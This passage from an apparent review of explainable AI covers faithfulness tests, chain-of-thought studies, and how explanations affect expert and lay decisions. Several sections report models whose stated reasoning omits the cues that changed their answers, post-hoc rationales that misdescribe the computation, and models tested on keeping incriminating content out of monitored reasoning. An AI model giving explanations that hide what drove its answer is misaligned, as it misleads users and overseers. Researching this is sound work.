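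A list of similar cases is faithful if the system is a k-nearest-neighbours program, because the program reaches its output by looking up those cases. For a neural network, the list is evidence about the applicant and may include people who resemble her in ways the network ignores. A program can instead look for cases that are close together in the network's internal representation. The officer then sees cases that the network treats alike, but has to guess what they have in common.

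### Writing the reasons out

A language model can produce a written rationale in two orders. With a chain of thought, the model M generates the reasoning c from the question x, and then generates the answer y from both:

c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c)

For a rationale after the fact, the order is reversed:

y ~ M(· | x), then c ~ M(· | x, y)

An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. It could still describe the computation correctly, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which it did not. Researchers traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it combined an addition routine with something like a lookup table for numbers "near 36" and "near 60". When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and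 carrying the one.

A chain of thought can at least influence the answer. But Barez and colleagues argue that a language model computes along many paths at once, and that a single sequence of sentences can describe only one.

### Deleting what the explanation names

The most direct check on an explanation is to delete or alter the inputs it names and run the model again. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* describes ERASER, a benchmark from 2020 that requires a model to make its prediction from the named inputs alone. This tests whether they are sufficient. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) lists sufficiency alongside comprehensiveness, which tests whether the output changes when the named inputs are missing:

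comprehensiveness = f(all inputs) − f(all inputs except those named)

sufficiency gap = f(all inputs) − f(only the inputs named)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency gap close to zero. Suppose the bank tells the applicant it refused her because of her high debt. Replacing the debt with "not high" lowers the risk by 0.50, so the explanation does well on comprehensiveness. But high debt alone gives a risk of only 0.20, which leaves a sufficiency gap of 0.50. An explanation that names both problems scores 0.60 on comprehensiveness and has no sufficiency gap.

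Testing an explanation by deleting inputs has the same difficulty as SHAP, since the tester has to put something in place of the missing input. A text with half its words removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change only because the input is strange. If two inputs carry the same information, deleting just one of them changes the output little.

Researchers also apply the test to chains of thought. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12 because 12 × 12 = 144. Deleting that step does not change the answer, so the step had little effect on it.

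### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model does. Adebayo and colleagues turned this requirement into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is a feature attribution that highlights the pixels in an image that mattered most. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. A random network has learned nothing, so a method that produces much the same map for it cannot be describing what the trained network learned. A method that only traced the outlines of objects would fail this test, though its maps could look convincing.

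In a related test, researchers shuffle the labels in the training data and retrain the network. At the bank, this would mean randomly changing which borrowers are recorded as having repaid. If missed payments still appeared in the explanations as a reason, the explanations would reflect common sense about lending rather than the model.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, says the tests showed that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the network's weights or its training data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, reporting that the result depends on the images used. It replaces them with images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. Only one object determines the label, so a good map should highlight that one. Guided Backpropagation passes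 this version of the test. The disagreement weakens the case for rejecting a method because it fails the original test. Passing that test does not show that a map is right either, because a map can change with the network and still be wrong.

### Comparing methods

An engineer with no correct explanation to compare against might run several explanation methods and see whether they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) reports that the methods often disagree, and that 84 percent of the data scientists interviewed encountered this problem in their daily work.

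The loan example suggests that methods disagree partly because they measure different things. The shares of 0.30 and 0.50 for the same debt are both correct. If each problem added a fixed amount to the risk, its share would be the same whether it was calculated by removing the problem, adding it, or averaging its effect over the orders in which problems can be added. The more the inputs interact, the more the methods can differ without any of them being wrong. An engineer therefore has to find out what each method measures before treating a disagreement as an error.

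*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods can also agree because they are wrong in the same way.

### Predicting the next output

If an explanation correctly describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Researchers call this simulatability. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 18 language models' explanations of their own answers. The models answered yes-or-no questions based on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. Five other language models then tried to predict each model's answer for a second record that differed in one or two details, once with the explanation and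 once without it.

The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement in accuracy the explanation achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 76 percent, it gains 6 of a possible 30 points, or 20 percent. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of their own workings.

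Some explanations misled the predictors. The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading it, which happened in 5.8 percent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 15.1 percent for the small Qwen 3 0.6B. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue towards four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

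These results are the best evidence that written rationales contain information about a model's behaviour. But the predictors were language models, which may use an explanation better or worse than a loan officer would. An explanation can also help with prediction without being true of the model. If the bank's model used postcodes and the explanation cited income, a reader would still predict most outputs correctly, because people in the same area tend to have similar incomes. She would wrongly predict the decision for a well-paid applicant from a poor area.

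### Planting a cue

Researchers can also test written reasons by planting a cue in the question. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the stated reasoning cites the hint. A loan file could contain such a cue by accident, for example a note from the branch manager saying he expects a refusal.

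Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023. In one version, they reordered the answer choices in the prompt's sample questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, but their explanations never mentioned it. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by up to 36 percent across a set of tasks, while the models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers.

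Models trained to reason at length before answering do better, but the results vary widely. Chen and colleagues tested two of them in 2025 with six types of cue, and Chua and Evans compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one in the same year. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the tests to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. A cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 percent of them.

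| Model | Study | Answers changed by a cue where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chua and Evans, 2025 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | Chua and Evans, 2025 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young, 2026 | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young, 2026 | 89.9% |
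| GPT-OSS-120B | Young, 2026 | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young, 2026 | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young, 2026 | 39.7% |

The three rates reported for DeepSeek-R1 are very different, so none of them can be treated as a fixed property of the model. Young suggests that his rate is higher than Chen and colleagues' because his cues were more explicit, he counted more kinds of response as acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies.

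The rate of acknowledgement also varied with the type of cue. The reasoning acknowledged a cue about unauthorised access to the answer key in 79.4 percent of cases, but a claim that the model had given the same answer before in only 35.5 percent. For the professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9 percent when a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue, and 97.3 percent under a procedure that first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and counted any match. The reasoning evidently mentioned the professor in most cases, but often didn't make clear that his opinion had decided the answer.

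Many products display only the final answer, so users may not see the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a cue had changed the model's answer. About two-thirds of the final answers did not acknowledge the cue. In 55.4 percent of cases, the model acknowledged it only in its reasoning, and in another 11.8 percent, it acknowledged it in neither the reasoning nor the answer.

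The information that sways a model may be somewhere in a long document. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as her political views. The evidence was either in the user's message or retrieved through a tool, and was either a plain summary or raw emails and notes. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. For all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this less often when the evidence came through a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often. A bank's system that reads an applicant's correspondence would work under conditions similar to those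 in which the reasoning was least informative.

### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can omit a cue and still be faithful in what it does include. They tested three small models, and at least 80 percent of the chains of thought failed the cue test. They replaced the failed chains with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases, and in one setting in 60 percent, so the reasoning had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the cue.

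Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for the same question. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90 percent for one model but below 50 percent for the other two. More samples made little difference when the cue was hidden in formatting or metadata. They conclude that some explanations that appear unfaithful are only incomplete.

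This is a fair criticism of using the cue test as the only measure. But Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors, and a cue that reverses the answer is surely one of them. The applicant also receives one rationale, not 16. If it discusses her debt at length but omits the manager's note that decided her case, she will contest the wrong thing. Sun calls the faithfulness of explanations an open validation problem because the tests' conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

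Developers are also cautious. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, says "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports, mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, that its chain of thought is less likely than its predecessor's to include incriminating information. The overview calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

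Many researchers rely on a model's stated reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 percent of them, a central claim depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. For papers on medical AI, the proportion was 14 out of 35.

### Whether an unfaithful rationale can still be useful

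Some researchers argue that a good explanation of a correct answer is valuable even if the model reached the answer in another way. Barez and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses a patient by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then justifies the diagnosis with textbook medicine. The doctor can still judge the justification as an argument by checking each step against the patient's results and her own knowledge, because its soundness doesn't depend on how the model reached the diagnosis.

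Barez and colleagues reply that such a rationale may lead doctors to trust the system too much and may hide systematic errors. If the model copies diagnoses from patients who were scanned on the same machine, every rationale could cite accepted medicine, and no single one would reveal the problem. The cue tests support this reply, because the models in them justified wrong answers as readily as right ones. A persuasive rationale is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct until somebody has checked it.

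They also consider the objection that faithfulness is too strict a standard, since people often rationalise their own decisions. They answer that investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas people often accept a chain of thought without checking it. Training can also teach a model to keep its real objectives out of its stated reasoning.

The disagreement depends partly on how much the reader can verify. An officer can easily check "she missed three payments" against the bank's file, but he needs the figures to check "applicants with this profile usually default." Even when every statement is true, he has to consider what the rationale may have left out. A careful officer with access to the file could use an unfaithful rationale as a list of points to investigate, but it would not tell the applicant why the bank refused her.

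## Fitting the explanation to experts and lay users

How much of an explanation a reader can check depends on what she already knows. A doctor's knowledge of the subject lets him judge whether an uneven border is a good reason to suspect skin cancer. An engineer's knowledge of the AI method lets her judge what it means when a program highlights part of a photograph. People can have either kind of knowledge without the other, so there are four kinds of user:

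| | Knows the AI method | Does not know the AI method |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject | A dermatologist who helped to train the program | A dermatologist who uses it |
| Does not know the subject | A software developer | A patient |

The same person can be an expert in one case and a lay user in another. A dermatologist who uses a program in his own field is almost a lay user when a different program analyzes his mother's brain scan.

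### One recommendation, three explanations

Suppose a program examines a photograph of a mole on a patient's calf, along with her medical record, and recommends that a doctor remove the mole and send it to a laboratory. It puts the probability of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, at 22 percent, and the clinic removes any mole above 10 percent. In this invented case, the dermatologist might read:

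> The estimated probability of melanoma is 22 percent (threshold 10). The estimate falls to 9 percent with the uneven lower border covered, and to 16 percent without the recorded growth since April. The program had no magnified image.

He can look at the border himself, ask the patient about the growth and take the missing image. The patient has different things to find out and to contribute:

> The program recommends removing this mole because it could be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Of 100 moles with this estimate, about 22 turn out to be melanoma and 78 do not. The program took into account that your mole has grown since April. If it has not grown, please tell your doctor.

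The clinic should only give her the figure of 22 in 100 if somebody has compared the program's estimates with laboratory results. The developer needs the results of more tests, including some that have nothing to do with medicine:

> Output 0.22, threshold 0.10. Lower border covered: 0.09. Growth entry removed: 0.16. Ruler beside the mole covered: 0.15.

Doctors may be more likely to put a ruler beside a mole that worries them, so a network can learn to associate rulers with melanoma. The developer has to fix this. The dermatologist and the patient don't need to know about it here, because the estimate with the ruler covered is 15 percent, which is still above the threshold. If covering the ruler had lowered the estimate to 8 percent, the recommendation would have depended on the ruler, and both of them would need to know.

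### An early program that left things out

MYCIN's explanations were the same for everyone. In the 1980s, Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, described a prototype that chose what to include according to the user's expertise, which the user entered as a number from 1 to 10. The builder of the system gave every concept a score for complexity and another for importance. The program then followed three rules:

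- It mentions a concept if its complexity lies between the user's expertise and that number plus 2.
- It also mentions a concept if its importance is at least 2 points above the user's expertise, however complex it is.
- It always mentions the first and last concepts in the chain, and connects whatever remains with broader statements.

One of Wallis and Shortliffe's examples explains how hyperparathyroidism, in which glands in the neck are overactive, causes kidney stones through six intermediate steps. They give the program's answers for expertise levels 3 and 6. The columns for levels 1 and 10 come from applying the same rules to their scores.

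| Step | Complexity | Importance | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cyclic AMP (a chemical messenger) | 9 | 1 | | | | |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | | | Shown | |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | Shown | | Shown | |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown | Shown | |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | Shown | | Shown | |
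| Calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 | Shown | | | |

A user at level 3 reads only that the overactive glands raise blood calcium and that this causes the stones. If she types MORE DETAIL, the program raises the upper limit on complexity by 2 and adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine to the explanation. When a complicated mechanism connects two simple concepts, the program adds a short text about the mechanism.

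The results are odd at both ends of the scale. A complete beginner gets four intermediate steps, including one with a complexity of 7, because the importance rule overrides the complexity rule. Someone at level 10 gets no intermediate steps, only the statement that the glands cause the stones. That may be enough for a specialist who knows the rest, but not for one who wants to check whether the program has the correct mechanism. The chapter reports no test with users, which might have revealed these problems.

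### Levels, requests and conversations

The simplest way to tailor an explanation is to assign each user a fixed level of expertise. GUIDON, which taught medical students from MYCIN's rules, had four levels, from beginner to expert. A single level is a crude measure, since a kidney specialist may know little about bones. Lacave and Díez add that a fixed user model doesn't account for what the user learns while using the system.

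If users can ask for more detail, the program doesn't need to estimate how much they already know, but they may not ask. Physicians using MYCIN could add a number to the WHY command to get a summary of several rules at once, but Wallis and Shortliffe report that they seldom did.

A user model that updates would make such requests less necessary. Wallis and Shortliffe proposed one but did not build it. If a physician knew the detailed biochemistry of one part of the hormone system, the model would assume she knew the other parts too, and it would correct itself if she then asked about one of them. If a model wrongly assumes that a user knows something, the explanation will leave it out with no sign that anything is missing.

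In a conversation, the user can say what she doesn't understand. Berman (2026), in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, found that people explaining medical judgements to each other often state a reason but leave out a premise. For example, a doctor might say "Your risk is higher because you smoke" without adding that smoking raises the risk. Almost any patient can supply that premise. But "Your risk is higher because your albumin is low" works only for a listener who knows what low albumin means, so how much the explainer can leave out depends on what the listener knows.

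Berman developed a way to generate shortened explanations from simple statistical models. Each explanation leaves out a premise for the reader to fill in, and the method is designed so that this premise is true of the model. In a workshop, orthopaedic surgeons found the explanations informative and could interpret them correctly. The workshop did not show that the surgeons would make better decisions.

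The thesis opens with a system that offered no such conversation, a neural network that the Swedish public employment service introduced in 2020 to recommend what support a jobseeker should get. It showed caseworkers ten factors behind each recommendation, such as the jobseeker's city, but not how each one had affected it. One caseworker complained that sometimes you cannot understand "what tilts the scale". The caseworkers knew their subject, so one follow-up question might have been enough for them.

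A language model can answer follow-up questions and rewrite the dermatologist's explanation for the patient in seconds, but each new version may introduce an error. The model could easily turn "With the uneven border covered, the estimate falls" into "the uneven border is a sign of cancer", which is a claim about the mole rather than the program. The clinic should check every version against the program's figures, as with text generated from a Bayesian network. Follow-up questions also depend on people noticing that they have not understood, and people tend to overrate their understanding.

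### Clinicians and wrong advice

A 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA* tested whether people who know a subject recognise a bad reason when they see one. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Everyone saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half also saw image-based explanations.

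| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from an accuracy of 73 percent without AI. With the biased model, the explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have helped modestly, but they clearly did not undo the harm.

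In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, first author Sarah Jabbour suggests that explanations may fail because the clinician has to understand what they are communicating. Years of reading X-rays do not teach a doctor what it means when a program highlights part of one. These clinicians knew medicine but were mostly unfamiliar with the AI methods, and understanding an image-based explanation requires some knowledge of both.

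Explanations of this kind may also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent unaided and 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction. It was 88.5 percent when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced that prediction, but this last increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias.

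Written reasons are easier for a doctor to check than a coloured image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, by then an old model. One of these groups got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another got a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third got step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the plain diagnosis.

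However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its advice more accurate. It was right in 80 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for the plain diagnosis and 65 percent for the first item on the list. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. They point out that this also removes the cases where the advice made the most difference, and that the reasoning still had an advantage in a regression controlling for whether the advice was correct. It is therefore uncertain how much of the gain came from the explanation.

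When GPT-4's advice was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4 percent of cases. With the plain diagnosis, they did so in 25.0 or 30.6 percent, depending on whether its brief explanation was correct. With the list, the figures were 63.3 and 80.0 percent. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians catch errors, but it did so only in comparison with the list, and was no better than the plain diagnosis. They suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

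Two further experiments from 2026 concern advice rather than explanations, but they also suggest that medical training is a weak safeguard against AI errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians followed an AI's incorrect classification of patients when choosing treatment, whatever they thought of AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of the 51 cases where they saw one. Physicians who did not see the suggestion made the same mistake in 19 of 47 cases, and the difference was not significant.

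### Quiz experts choosing when to listen

Experts do better in a setting where they get quick feedback. For *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues organised two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems built on older language models. On some questions, teams had to decide whether to let an AI answer before they could see its answer. Teams could mute an AI they distrusted, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. But only 9 percent of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73 percent came too late.

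For other questions, the team settled on an answer, saw the answers of two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4 percent, but the final answers were right 81.7 percent. Overall, teams rarely over-relied on the AIs by giving up a correct answer for a wrong one (1.7 percent of cases) or under-relied on them by failing to adopt an available correct answer (3.9 percent). But under-reliance rose to 64.5 percent when one of the AIs agreed with the team's wrong first answer.

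When teams revised an answer, they cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8 percent of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0 percent and the explanations in only 4.4 percent. Players tended to choose explanations with quotations and with wording similar to the question, but coherent reasoning or an understanding of the question was a better sign that the answer was right. Reference to specific clues in the question was one of the best predictors of both the players' choices and correct answers. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when the explanation cited such clues, but Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so easier questions may have produced better ones.

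Skill at the quiz did not predict skill at using the AIs. At least one strong team ignored good advice too often, and at least one weak team followed bad advice too often. Teams got better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones as the tournament went on, but quiz players learn the right answer within a minute, while a radiologist may never find out that she missed a tumour.

### The same explanation for patients and physicians

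Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied lay users and physicians. They showed 623 people without medical training 12 photographs each and asked whether each one showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone got advice that was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. The table shows how the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

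| What people saw with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| A heatmap of the important regions | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| A written rationale from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written rationale made people more likely to follow the advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Because the advice was mostly right, they gained 7.7 points overall with the rationale and 4.8 points with only the prediction and the model's confidence. If the same gains and losses applied to a program that was right half the time, people would lose about 4 points with the rationale and about 3 without it.

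The rationales rarely contained made-up details. In one case, the model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the rationale was that one half of the mole did not match the other. A lay user can see that this is true by looking at the mole. But she doesn't know how uneven a harmless mole can be, so checking the rationale makes her more confident in a wrong answer.

The 153 primary care physicians had to name a skin disease without a list of options. Every kind of AI support helped them greatly, and they gained most from the prediction without an explanation. Xu and colleagues describe experienced physicians as resilient to the AI's errors. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead author says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

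The comparison between the two groups does not fully support this because their tasks were different, as the paper acknowledges. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The lay users started at 69.7 percent, so their accuracy could fall much further. Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which is a fairer comparison, though medical students are not lay users. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the effect of the explanations decreases sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

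### Mistaking the model for the world

Lay users can also understand an explanation and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a program predicts heart disease partly from the number of medicines a patient takes, and tells him that it would rate his risk as low if he took fewer. This may be true of the program, but he could die if he concludes that he should stop taking his medicines.

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested for this mistake with a less dangerous example. Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. A control group heard nothing about AI. A prediction group learned that an AI system had used nine factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. An explanation group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have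 predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Participants rated each factor from 0 to 100 on whether they would expect people with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. In the first experiment, with 93 people, the counterfactuals made participants more willing to recommend the factors, including ones such as expensive haircuts that are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one. The explanation group's ratings of how well the factors predicted salary were not significantly higher than the prediction group's, so the counterfactuals had changed beliefs about what causes a high salary, not just about what goes with one. The effect was fairly small and did not appear for education and employment sector, which people already thought worth changing.

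The second experiment, with 271 people, found the same effect and tested a warning. Half of the people in each group read a note that a factor may be correlated with salary without causing it. In the prediction and explanation groups, the note also said that "AI systems learn correlations in data", and the explanation group's note added that the explanations were about correlations too. Among people in the explanation group who read the note, willingness to recommend the factors fell to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. Their expectations about who earns more did not change significantly, so the note had not simply made them doubt everything. Participants saw the note again before answering the questions, so it might work less well as small print that a patient reads once.

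Such a warning has to fit the decision. If a bank decides by a score, an applicant can change the decision by changing what the score depends on, even if that doesn't make her more likely to repay. The warning would be correct about her chances of repaying but could discourage her from taking a step that would get her the loan.

People who understand the AI method can still read too much into an explanation. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues reported in 2020 that data scientists over-trusted and misused tools for interpreting models, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Upol Ehsan and colleagues found that people with and without a background in AI both had unwarranted faith in numbers, though for different reasons.

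### Whether experts need detail and lay users need simplicity

Designers often assume that experts need detailed explanations and lay users need simple ones. This is sensible for vocabulary, since the developer needs "threshold 0.10" to do their work but the patient with the mole has no use for it.

Expertise is a less reliable guide to how long an explanation should be. The step-by-step reasoning that Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists averaged 189 words and the list of diagnoses 209, yet radiologists given the list followed wrong advice far more often. Radiologists working on cases in their own specialty also benefited from the reasoning, but not significantly from the list. The benefit seems to have come from having an argument to examine. A specialist may also want less than a beginner, and MYCIN's successor was designed on that assumption, leaving out steps that an expert already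 knew.

Simpler explanations can be worse for lay users. The sentence about the office plant was already very simple, and the remedy was to add sentences. Tešić and Hahn suggest that counterfactuals with several factors might mislead people less, though readers would take longer over them and might like them less. A patient who reads that her mole is uneven also needs to know that many harmless moles are uneven. A dermatologist already knows this, so the patient's explanation should be longer in this respect.

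None of these experiments gave domain experts and lay users the same cases with both short and long explanations. Such a study would be hard to design because, if the photographs are difficult enough to test dermatologists, lay users may do little better than guess, leaving little room for wrong advice to lower their accuracy. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring how often each group changes a correct first answer after reading a wrong explanation.

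## Measuring whether an explanation helped

Researchers can test whether an explanation helped by counting how often people give up a correct first answer. Many use simpler measures, such as asking people whether they liked the explanation. The table ranks six measures from weakest to strongest evidence that an explanation improves decisions, using the bank's loan officers as an example.

| Measure | What a researcher asks or counts | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
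|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "Do you like the explanations?" | Officers may be willing to use the system | Whether they understood anything |
| Felt understanding | "Do you understand why the system refused this loan?" | The explanation seems clear | Whether they are mistaken |
| Tested understanding | Questions with right answers, such as which input counted most | Officers can get information from the explanation | Whether they can use it in a new case |
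| Prediction of the output | "What will the system say about this applicant?" | Officers know roughly how the system behaves | Whether they notice when it is wrong |
| Reliance | How often officers follow the recommendation | The explanation changes what they do | Whether the change is for the better, unless the researcher counts right and wrong advice separately |
| Accuracy of the final decision | How many loans officers judge correctly | Officers decide better with the explanation than without it | Why they do |

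This order suits someone who has a decision to make. For the refused applicant, a better final measure would be whether she finds the mistake in her credit file. None of the six measures shows whether an explanation is faithful. Testing that requires tests on the model itself.

People's opinions can be a misleading measure of whether an explanation helped them. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias. In another experiment it cites, people who were more confident in their performance did worse.

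Asking people how much they rely on a system is not a good substitute for observing them. Sun found a correlation of 0.43 between people's questionnaire answers about relying on a system and how often they followed its advice, which means the answers accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in behaviour.

### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

Researchers often ask people to predict an AI's output because the answers are easy to mark. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task, since users of a real system have to make their own decisions. They compared the two tasks using the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was correct on 75 percent of them.

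In the first experiment, 183 people learned how much fat each meal contained, saw an explanation and predicted whether the AI would put the fat content above a certain percentage. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. The explanations showed either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
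|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI's explanation (left) or recommendation (right) was wrong | Similar meals 40%, ingredients 41% | Similar meals 63%, ingredients 48% |

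A designer who relied on people's preferences in the second experiment would have chosen the explanation that showed ingredients, even though people caught fewer of the AI's errors with it than with the other explanation. The prediction scores would have given the designer no reason to choose either one.

People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can judge a meal without reading it. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient lists took more effort, so people judging meals accepted the recommendation instead of checking it. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, so thinking aloud, a standard research method, may have changed the behaviour it was meant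 to reveal.

The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But the evidence comes from one simple task with a simulated AI, so it shows that results from a proxy task can fail to carry over, not that they usually do.

### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

The usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance, including those in *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024), don't account for what the user would have done alone. If a loan officer had decided to refuse a loan before the system recommended refusal, his decision is no evidence of how much he relies on the system.

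Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer, see the advice and then answer again. They count only the cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both, and calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = (cases in which the person was wrong and adopted right advice) / (all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right)

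relative self-reliance = (cases in which the person was right and resisted wrong advice) / (all cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong)

Suppose a loan officer assesses 100 applications, each of which should be either approved or refused. The AI gets 80 right, and the officer, working alone, gets 70 right. When they agree, he keeps his answer.

| First answers | Cases | Right in the end with AI-only support | Right in the end with an explanation | Right in the end with perfect discrimination |
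|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
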